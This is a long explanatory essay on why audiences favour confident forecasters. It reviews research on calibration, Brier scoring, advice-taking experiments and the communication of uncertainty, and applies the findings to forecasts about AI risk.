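# Why audiences reward confident forecasters, and what that means for AI risk communication

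## Confidence, accuracy and calibration

People often have to choose whom to believe before anyone can check who is right. Patients hear two doctors disagree, investors listen to rival analysts, and governments take advice about dangers that have not yet arrived. How sure a speaker sounds is one of the few things a listener can judge on the spot. Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying how much people rely on it and how much they should. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) has the same problem. Researchers and company heads give very different dates for machines that match human abilities, and very different odds of a catastrophe, and nobody can yet check their estimates.

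*Expressed confidence* is how sure a speaker sounds or says they are. It may differ from how sure they feel, as when a salesman hides his doubts or a shy expert sounds hesitant about something she is sure of. *Accuracy* is how close a forecast comes to what happens. Expressed confidence does not necessarily indicate accuracy.

### What "confident" can mean

The word "confident" has at least three meanings. It can describe a firm manner, such as speaking in a steady voice without hedging. It can describe a probability near 0 or 1, as when a pollster puts a candidate's chances at 98%. It can also describe conviction about what should be done.

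A forecaster can speak firmly and be sure how to prepare for an event while thinking the event unlikely. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious flood next year at 10%, the damage at £10 million, and the cost of a barrier that would prevent it at £200,000. The expected loss without the barrier is £1 million, five times the cost of the barrier, so the engineer can say "ten per cent" firmly and be quite sure that the town should build. But 10% is also a fairly confident forecast of no flood. A listener who notices only the firm tone may think the engineer predicted a flood, and feel cheated when the year stays dry.

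In *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, the writer Julia Galef separates "social confidence", meaning self-assurance, from "epistemic confidence", meaning how certain a person is of a belief, and argues that influence depends mostly on self-assurance. Galef's main example is Jeff Bezos, who told Amazon's first investors that the company had about a 70% chance of failing and still raised the money. Galef looked at the reasons early investors had given and found that they mentioned his passion, energy and preparation, but never that Amazon was a sure thing. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each and went ahead with both. Yet someone who apparently worked with Musk seems to have noticed his self-assurance but not those odds, saying in a widely shared quotation that Musk "literally cannot conceive of failing".

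The Bezos story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surviving remarks come from investors who backed a company that then succeeded. There are no quotations from those who heard "30%" and declined to invest. But the examples do show that a person can state low odds, sound assured and act decisively at the same time.

### Calibration and overconfidence

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gave the standard definition. A person is calibrated at 80%, for example, if 80% of the statements they give that probability turn out true in the long run. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident.

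A single outcome can rarely show that a forecaster's probability was wrong. Someone who gives a claim a 0.7 chance of being true has not made a mistake if it proves false, because they also gave it a 0.3 chance of being false. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 prove true, then, as Lichtenstein and colleagues put it, "there is something wrong with these assessments". Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a listener who has heard only one cannot measure it.

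*Overconfidence* here means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, as with probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists have used the word in three ways, according to *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008): overestimating one's own performance, believing oneself better than other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are correct. The third, which Moore and Healy call "overprecision", is the one that matters for forecasts. It is also the most persistent. People tend to overrate their scores on hard tasks but think themselves worse than others, and both errors reverse on easy tasks. In contrast, Moore and Healy found little sign of people being too unsure of what they know. When researchers ask people for a range that is 90% likely to contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it less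 than half the time.

Weather forecasters are the encouraging exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that the forecasters were quite well calibrated and suggested that years of daily practice with probabilities might explain this, though they did not consider the evidence conclusive.

### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, one needs a way of marking probabilities. The usual one comes from the weather service. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were playing up to whatever marking scheme their employers used, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gave them no reason to. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's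 original version adds up the gaps for every possible outcome, so for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2, twice the figures used here.)

The score gives no advantage to bluffing, and a little algebra shows why. Let the true chance of an event be *p* and the stated chance *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − *q*)²; otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is therefore

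*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the randomness of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Brier made a similar point when he wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". Some of Brier's colleagues were overconfident. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that he tabulated, it rained on only half the occasions to which forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more.

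Good calibration alone does not make a good forecaster. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who correctly splits the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with 10%, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), an introduction to forecast scoring, explains that the Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones ("resolution"), plus a penalty for miscalibration. Forecasters therefore do well to move towards 0 and 1, but only when they know enough to justify it.

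### Why one outcome flatters the overconfident

Suppose two forecasters predict twenty independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Forecaster A says 70% every time, while forecaster B says 95%. A's expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and B's is 0.21 + (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725. A is the better forecaster, and the entire difference comes from B's miscalibration.

Overconfidence takes a while to show in a forecaster's scores. Suppose A gives every event a 70% chance and B gives every event 95%, and both are scored by squared error, where lower is better. When an event happens, A scores 0.3² = 0.09 and B scores 0.05² = 0.0025, so B gains 0.0875 on A. When it doesn't, A scores 0.7² = 0.49 and B scores 0.95² = 0.9025, so B loses 0.4125. One miss therefore cancels B's gains from more than four hits, and B scores better overall only if more than 82.5% of the events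 happen.

| Events so far | B has the better score if | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it happens | 70% |
| 5 | all 5 happen | 0.7⁵ = 17% |
| 10 | at least 9 happen | 2.8% + 12.1% = 15% |
| 20 | at least 17 happen | 7.2% + 2.8% + 0.7% + 0.1% = 11% |

The chance that B is ahead falls less smoothly than these rows show, because misses come in whole numbers. After six events, B can have missed once and still be ahead, so the chance rises back to 42%. After a hundred events, it is below 1%.

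The top row matters for public argument because elections resolve only once, as does the question of whether a given kind of AI will exist by a given year. On such questions, the overconfident forecaster usually looks better. When an event is more likely than not, a forecaster who exaggerates its probability beats the honest forecaster whenever it occurs, which is most of the time. Exaggerating in the other direction loses more often than it wins, so B needs to know which outcome is likelier, but doesn't need to know anything that A doesn't.

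Luck matters even more when many forecasters compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests in which 300 forecasters answered 100 questions, a far longer record than most public commentators have. The forecasters ranged evenly from perfect knowledge of the true probabilities to typical errors of 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won. The accurate forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while the less accurate ones' answers varied more, and a few of them scored higher by luck. The effect weakened when Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters. The model also assumes that each person's errors are independent, which won't be true of real forecasters who read the same news.

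MacKay, who has taken part in a football forecasting contest at the University of York, points out that when only the winner gets a prize, forecasters lose the incentive to report their real probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule. Players in second or third place with a few matches left do best to gamble on more definite forecasts than they believe. MacKay, who was leading near the end of the first contest, made more cautious forecasts to protect the lead.

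Audiences may not judge forecasts the way Brier's score does, which squares errors and so penalizes large misses disproportionately. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of how lay people make and judge numerical predictions, such as tomorrow's high temperature. Participants cared a lot about the difference between exactly right and slightly wrong, and progressively less about each further unit of error. They would accept a larger average error for a better chance of being exactly right.

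Dietvorst studied single-number predictions, not probabilities, so applying the result to A and B is a guess. Suppose it does apply, and a listener adds up the gaps between forecast and outcome without squaring them, which already penalizes big misses less than the Brier score does. A's average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32. B now wins in the long run as well, and a forecaster who said 100% every time would do better than either. An audience that judged this way would not spot the overconfident forecaster even with a longer track record.

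### Measuring how far advice moves people

Most experiments on whether listeners follow the more confident speaker share one design. A participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a revised one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), for example, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own answer and an adviser's, which the computer had drawn at random from earlier students' answers, and gave a final answer. Yaniv paid a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

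The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight given to advice is 0 if the person ignores the adviser and 1 if the person adopts the adviser's figure outright. One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the Suez Canal opened. The first guess is 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A student who settles on 1885 has moved 20 years out of a possible 75, a weight of 0.27, which is the average Yaniv found. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who split the difference would have been within two years of the truth. The answer doesn't always lie between the two guesses, but averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, so researchers treat a weight of about 0.5 as the sensible benchmark when neither party is known to be better. Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less weight than that. Yaniv's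 explanation is that people can recall the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when experimenters had made the adviser sound poor, and 48% when they had made the adviser sound good. Once the analysis accounted for those descriptions, the actual quality of the advice did not help predict how far people moved. People also seem to rely more on unfamiliar advisers when the advice is harder to check. When participants knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, which include forecasts.

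Researchers commonly record a participant who moves away from the advice as a zero on this measure, which hides any backlash against the adviser. Nearly all the studies were also done on a computer with an anonymous adviser. Bailey and colleagues found too few studies with data on the adviser's confidence to analyse it.

In everyday life, more confident people are often somewhat better informed, so an experiment has to vary confidence separately from accuracy to isolate its effect. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, did this with invented advisers who helped participants guess people's weights from photographs. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average and others about 30%, and within each group some were right five times in a row and others were wrong five times in a row. A second study also varied whether participants could find out how accurate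 the adviser had been. When they could not, the more confident advisers influenced them more, whether right or wrong. Psychologists call this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the *confidence heuristic*.

Laboratory advisers of this kind read from a script, but public forecasters choose their own words and can see which ones get them quoted, hired or invited back. If audiences favour forecasters who sound certain, some forecasters may learn to claim more certainty than they have, and those who refuse may lose their audience. However, exaggerating may eventually damage forecasters' reputations, or listeners may prefer an honest "70%" when it is expressed well. Does audience demand make public forecasts less calibrated?

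## Why listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and when they stop

Audiences can push forecasters towards overconfidence only if they reward it. They are often right to prefer a speaker who sounds sure, but this preference misleads them when uninformed people learn to sound sure too.

### When the inference is reasonable

Suppose half the people who offer an opinion on some subject are experts, and that experts sound certain 60% of the time and non-experts 20% of the time. Among 200 speakers, 60 experts and 20 non-experts will sound certain. Since 60 of those 80 are experts, a listener who hears someone sound certain should raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker is an expert from 50% to 75%. Only 40 of the 120 speakers who hesitate are experts, so hesitation should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%.

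How much a listener can learn from a speaker's certainty depends on how much more often experts sound certain than non-experts do, which is three times as often here. If non-experts bluff 40% of the time, the probability that a speaker who sounds certain is an expert should fall from 75% to 60%. If they bluff 60% of the time, as often as experts are sure, it should fall to 50%, and the listener learns nothing from the speaker's tone. A speaker who sounds certain is also less likely to be an expert where experts are scarce. When only one speaker in ten is an expert, hearing certainty raises the probability to just 25%, even at the original rate of bluffing.

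A listener who can judge only by tone can't tell how much bluffing there is. Someone who learned to trust confident speakers among careful colleagues will still give a confident claim a 75% chance of being true when it comes from a panel of bluffers.

In some real settings, confidence is a useful sign of accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that eyewitnesses who are very sure when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, provided the police run the test properly, and that hesitant first identifications are error-prone. More generally, Moore and Bazerman (2022) write in *Leadership & overconfidence* that confidence and later performance usually go together, though not strongly. They suggest that ability probably produces both.

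The inference should work best when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two friends choosing a restaurant both lose if they end up at the bad one, so the friend who has heard good reports has reason to sound sure, and the other has reason to give way. A used-car dealer's interests conflict with the buyer's, so the buyer has less reason to trust a confident promise that an old car will last five more years. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) uses both examples and traces the confidence heuristic to game-theory work by Thomas and McFadyen, who showed that the heuristic lets people with shared interests pool what they know efficiently.

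Pulford and colleagues first tested this with 56 students, who worked in pairs to pick a culprit out of nine photographs. One member of each pair had a police-style composite picture that was a good likeness of the culprit. The other had one that did not look much like anybody. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not show each other the composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

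The pair went with the member who had the good likeness of the culprit on 61% of trials and with the other member on 32%. People with a poor likeness picked the culprit only 7% of the time in a pilot study without discussion, but 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. One student, on hearing that a partner was 75 to 80% sure, answered, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

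A second experiment, with 82 students, replaced the faces with a choice between two geometric shapes, and the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because someone with weak evidence would guess right about half the time. Pilot results (53% correct with weak evidence and 90.5% with strong) suggest that two people who never spoke would both have chosen the right shape on about 48% of trials, and talking raised this to 86%.

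In a third experiment, 78 students did the shapes task, some face to face and some by instant message, and the channel made no detectable difference. The better-informed partner usually signaled that they knew more by naming an answer first, which they did on 73% of trials. But people who named an answer first were also more likely to get their way when their evidence was weak, and among people with weak evidence, the more dominant ones prevailed more often. So even when nobody gains from misleading a partner, a quick and forceful manner has some influence of its own.

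These experiments varied people's evidence, and their confidence changed with it. A partner with the better picture could also mention details such as the ears or the haircut, so tone was not the only thing that persuaded people.

### Preferring the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, isolated the effect of confidence with two fictional financial advisers. Across three experiments, college students saw both advisers' estimates of the probability that each of 24 stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other favored the same direction on every stock but gave probabilities about 15 points more extreme, such as 80% instead of 65%. Both advisers got the direction right on 18 stocks.

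In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a Wake Forest University press release on the research. In the last two experiments, the adviser's confidence made students think the adviser knew more. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made, although both advisers had made the same number.

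Some of this preference may come from how the students scored the advisers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser said 75% about every stock and the overconfident one said 90%. If 18 of the 24 forecasts were right, their Brier scores would be 0.1875 and 0.21, slightly better for the moderate adviser. But a student who counted which adviser came closer on each stock would have put the overconfident one ahead, 18 to 6. Sah and colleagues raise this possibility in their critique of the design. They also note that the students seem to have had no money at stake in the choice, and so had little reason to keep careful count.

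In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking, seemed to lean further towards the overconfident adviser. By contrast, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. Both results could be right, because enjoying thought and stopping to question a first impression may be different traits. Neither gives much reason to assume that an educated audience will resist overconfidence.

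In an experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore, which Moore and Bazerman describe, people bet on confidence even when they had good reason to know that it carried no information. The researchers gave people a maths test, told some at random that they had done very well and others that they had done poorly, and then gave everyone an equivalent test. The two groups scored about the same. Observers, who knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random, bet that the confident group would do better, which cost them money. The observers may have believed that feeling confident helps people do maths, rather than reading confidence as a sign of skill. If so, they were wrong about that too, since raising people's confidence did not improve their scores.

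### Confidence and status

Groups often reward confidence with status. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) ran six studies on this in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. The first three, which included experiments as well as observation, found that overconfident people gained higher status both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting ones. The overconfidence studied was people's belief that they were better than others, not overprecision, which is the kind that matters for forecasts.

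A fourth study looked at the behaviour that connects overconfidence with status. Moore and Bazerman list the usual signals of confidence as speaking first, speaking more, interrupting, speaking loudly and adopting an expansive posture. These are all easy to fake, and none commits the speaker to anything that others could later check.

According to the theory, groups give status to overconfident people, and wanting status makes people overconfident. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a replication of the fifth study, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and supports the second claim. It does not test how groups respond to overconfident people, which matters more for public forecasting.

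### The case that listeners reward calibration

Rival research holds that listeners are cleverer than this. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked college students to judge witnesses in invented cases. In one experiment, summarized by the British Psychological Society, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and the students at first believed the confident one more. The students then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, a mistake only the confident witness had been sure about, and they now found the unconfident witness more credible.

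Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, ran two more experiments on opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants favoured the witness who had been sure when right and unsure when wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom they believed. On this view, people without other information presume that a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's knowledge, and they drop the presumption once they have evidence against it.

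These experiments use "calibration" more loosely than forecasters do, calling a witness calibrated if she shows more confidence in true statements than in false ones. This is closer to what forecasters call resolution, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, and a witness could have it while being far too confident overall. So these results don't show that an audience would notice if a forecaster's 90% claims came true only 75% of the time.

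Listeners may also care whether the speaker's confidence was justified at the time. If a witness confidently identifies a passenger but actually saw the man's identical twin, the witness is wrong but had good grounds for being sure. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, treat the quality of a speaker's evidence as a third factor in trust, alongside confidence and accuracy. Forecasters can also be wrong despite good evidence, since an event with a well-founded 90% forecast will still fail to happen one time in ten.

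### When feedback is free, costly or missing

Listeners may be drawn to confidence or to calibration. Both explanations lead to the same prediction until the listener finds out whether the adviser was right. Sah and colleagues tested them in weight-guessing experiments by varying what participants could find out. The advisers sounded either about 95% or about 30% sure, and were either right every time or wrong every time.

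In Study 1, 184 people learned the true weight after each photograph, then answered questions about their adviser's credibility, covering areas such as competence, reliability and trust. Confident advisers scored slightly higher than less confident ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5) but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84), as the calibration account predicts. Accuracy still affected ratings more than confidence did, with accurate advisers averaging 3.84 and inaccurate ones 2.53.

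These ratings give a rough estimate of when bluffing helps an adviser. An adviser who doesn't know whether a good or a bad run is coming gains 0.33 points by sounding sure if the run is good and loses 0.61 if it is bad, so sounding sure raises the expected rating when the chance of a good run is above about 65%. In Study 2, where accurate advisers gained only 0.14 from confidence and inaccurate ones lost 0.59, the threshold rises to about 81%. The experiment had only perfect and hopeless advisers, so these figures may not hold for advisers in between. But they suggest that an adviser who is usually right can benefit from exaggerating even when the audience sees every result.

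Study 1 also measured how far people moved towards the advice. On five further photographs every adviser was right and none stated any confidence. People who had seen their adviser succeed moved 84% of the way, and people who had seen their adviser fail moved 54%. Whether the adviser had sounded confident earlier made no significant difference. (The formula ignored the direction of the move, so someone who backed away from the advice would also have counted as influenced by it.)

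Study 2 varied the feedback given to 377 people. One group got it free, another got none, and a third could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket. The average weight of advice was as follows.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | .72 | .63 |
| One lottery ticket | .77 | .54 |
| None | .93 | .60 |

When feedback was free, people gave accurate advisers much more weight than inaccurate ones (.82 against .53), and advisers' confidence had no statistically significant effect. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect, and people gave accurate and inaccurate advisers about the same weight (.77 and .79).

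It was reasonable for people to give less weight to the unconfident adviser. Someone's saying they are only 30% sure of a figure is a good reason to hold back, and doing so would have been the right response if the advisers had been honest. But a false claim to be 95% sure persuaded people as much as a true one.

Participants found confident advisers less credible without feedback (3.54) than when free feedback had shown the advisers to be right (4.41). Yet they followed confident, accurate advisers about as closely without feedback (.89) as with it (.84). Asking people how much they trust a forecaster may therefore understate how much the forecaster influences them.

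When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Out of five opportunities, they did so an average of 1.58 and 0.63 times, respectively. Declining was often sensible because nobody could win more than two tickets on any photograph, so the gap between the groups matters more than how often either group chose feedback. The confident but inaccurate adviser had the most to lose from a check, and sounding confident made a check less likely.

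Confident advisers had about twice the influence of unconfident ones among people who never bought feedback (.83 against .42), but confidence made no difference among those who did (.67 against .68). Sah and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison, because people chose whether to buy feedback. The buyers may have been warier from the start.

Price and Stone's students went on preferring the overconfident adviser even when they could see the results, probably in large part because the exaggeration was modest. An adviser who says 90% and is right 75% of the time is much harder to catch than one who claims to be 95% sure and is wrong five times out of five. Even if each of an adviser's 90% claims really had a 90% chance of being right, the adviser would get 18 or fewer right out of 24 about 3% of the time. A careful tally would therefore leave some doubt, and few people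 keep one. A public forecaster who exaggerates is more likely to resemble the adviser who is right 75% of the time.

Over 90% of the participants in each of the two studies by Sah and colleagues were students, and Price and Stone, Pulford and colleagues, and Tenney and colleagues (2007) also relied on students. The tasks were also artificial. Advice on the photographs was a line of text, and free feedback came immediately. Someone who wants to check a commentator's record may have to wait years and then spend an afternoon looking up old columns, which is a greater burden than giving up a lottery ticket. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues could not cover advisers' confidence, so it doesn't show how far these results hold elsewhere.

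### Judging advisers without an answer key

When nobody tells people who was right, they can still judge advisers to some extent by comparing the advice with what they already believe. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, over 500 trials, with advice from four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser said "I'm sure" only when right, and the other said it whether it was right or not. All four sounded sure equally often, so none could earn more trust just by sounding confident more often.

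Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such signal. Across both groups, participants rated the accurate advisers and the calibrated advisers as more competent, with no reliable difference between the groups. The result is encouraging but not firm, because neither preference was statistically significant in the group without feedback alone, which had only 23 people.

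Pescetelli and Yeung think that people count how often an adviser agrees with them, and give more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer. On a question with two possible answers, if the listener is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54%. The advisers differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement, a difference that takes many trials to notice. A listener who is only guessing will agree with every adviser half the time, however accurate the adviser is. Agreement is therefore least useful on hard questions, when people most need help choosing an adviser.

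Agreement can also mislead. If a listener and an adviser read the same newspapers, they will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will make the adviser look better than they are. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made listeners' and advisers' judgements depend on each other and found that trust became distorted in predictable ways.

Even people who have evidence that an adviser is overconfident tend not to discount the adviser enough. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* adjusted for advisers whose confidence was generally too high, but much less than an ideal listener would have. They also made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one judgement to the next, although those changes were a good guide to when the adviser was right.

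### When overconfidence comes to light

Outside these tasks, being exposed as overconfident may harm people less than the witness experiments suggest. The early studies of status took place in settings where others were unlikely to discover how able anyone was. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, found that group members still viewed overconfident people positively after their overconfidence was revealed.

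This is hard to reconcile with Tenney's witnesses, who lost credibility over a single confident mistake. Part of the explanation may be that a group member who overrated their own ability may still be energetic and good company, whereas a witness is useful only if the testimony is true.

The way people express confidence also seems to matter. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), by Tenney and several of the researchers behind the status studies, found that overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones, whether they expressed their confidence in words or through their manner. Once observers saw how they had performed, those who had put their confidence into words lost standing, while those who had shown it only in their manner largely kept their advantage. Observers can see that "I'll get nine out of ten" was false when the person gets five, but a firm voice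 or upright posture makes no specific claim to check.

Politicians can sound confident with less risk of being proved wrong by making vague promises. Moore and Bazerman point out that Joe Biden took less risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by naming a rate of economic growth that the country might not reach. Forecasters can also get the benefits of confidence without the risk by sounding sure and leaving out the probability.

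## Which ways of expressing uncertainty cost an adviser trust

Listeners treat doubt about what a speaker knows differently from doubt about the event itself. A forecaster who is unsure about a baseball game can say "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" or "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win". Both sentences admit that the Cubs may lose, but "I am not sure" is partly about the speaker, who may not know much about baseball. Someone who can put a number on the game has presumably looked into it.

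### Doubting yourself and doubting the outcome

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that distinguished advisers saying they were unsure from advice that was itself uncertain. In the first six, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser, and all of it was good because the researchers took it from betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but", and the researchers separately varied whether the advice itself was certain or uncertain. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

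Advisers who said they were not sure got clearly worse ratings, but uncertain advice usually did at least as well as certain advice. The table combines results from *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (a 2022 blog post by an economist who makes population projections for local councils) and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

| What the adviser said | Rating compared with "The Cubs will win" |
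|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that the Cubs will win" | No different |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |

Participants did not mind ranges either, such as a forecast that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

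The result for "probably" is odd, because "will probably win" means almost the same as "are more likely to win". Perhaps "probably" sounds like the speaker is backing away from a flat prediction, whereas "more likely" compares two teams, and a person can be sure of a comparison. That would also explain why "a 57% chance" beat a flat prediction while "X% confident" only equalled it, since "confident" makes the number describe the speaker.

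These experiments support Galef's distinction between self-assurance and certainty better than the stories about Bezos and Musk do. People did not think less of an adviser who sounded assured for giving a modest probability such as 57%.

### Why a range can persuade

People can rate an adviser highly without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), measured what people did with uncertain advice. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Ten of the studies were about sport, one about COVID-19 deaths and one about the preferences of other survey respondents. Participants made their own estimate and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a *confidence interval*, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer. In one American football study, for example, everyone read that the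 model's best prediction was 45 total points, and half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own estimate or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and in seven of them the difference was statistically significant. The difference was typically about 3 percentage points.

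| Study | Participants | Chose the adviser's figure, no range | Chose it with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball (the one exception) | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| American football (the largest study) | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's preferences | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, the range raised the weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52. These effects are small compared with how much good advice people disregarded. The model beat the participants in every study where the researchers meant the advice to be good, but participants still usually preferred their own figure.

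One of two explanations Gaertig and Simmons offer for the effect of a range is that it may make the adviser more believable. People know that football scores are hard to predict, so an adviser who gives a range seems to understand the problem. In the study of preferences, people rated the accuracy of the adviser's best guesses at 5.37 out of 9 without a range, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range, although the guesses were the same. Their ratings of their own guesses did not change.

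A range may also show people that their own guess is far off. When Gaertig and Simmons split the COVID-19 results, people whose first guess lay outside the model's range gave the advice a weight of 0.56, against 0.49 for similar people who never saw the range. But for people whose guess lay inside it, seeing the range reduced the weight from 0.43 to 0.37, apparently because it showed them that their own answer was reasonable. This suggests that a forecaster whose honest range is very wide may lose influence by stating it, because most listeners' guesses will fall inside it. The sports studies are evidence against this, though, since most guesses there fell inside the range and it still did no harm overall. The researchers did not plan either comparison in advance.

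Ranges also helped bad advisers. In one baseball study, the "adviser" was a random number between 13 and 26, offered as the number of hits in a game. Participants' own guesses were more accurate, but adding a range still raised the share of choices that went to the random number from 31.1% to 35.4%. An adviser who knows nothing can therefore give a range about as easily as sound confident. Showing people the adviser's earlier forecasts alongside the results did not detectably change the effect of the range in any of the three studies that tried it.

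### Listeners who distrust high confidence

An average across a sample can hide opposite reactions to confidence. Palmeira and Heath divided people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. The split appeared both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on subjects including financial advice, product performance and sport.

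So no single level of confidence will impress everybody. But Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions looked more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. It makes sense for listeners to look for this, because a forecaster who says 75% about everything may be unable to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Varied confidence doesn't prove skill, though, since a forecaster could vary the numbers at random, and listeners would need to know the outcomes to find out.

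### Official figures and scientific predictions

Scientists and statisticians often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. The experiments used figures about the past or present, so the results apply to forecasts only by analogy.

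In the first experiment, people read an estimate of unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only the estimate, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21.

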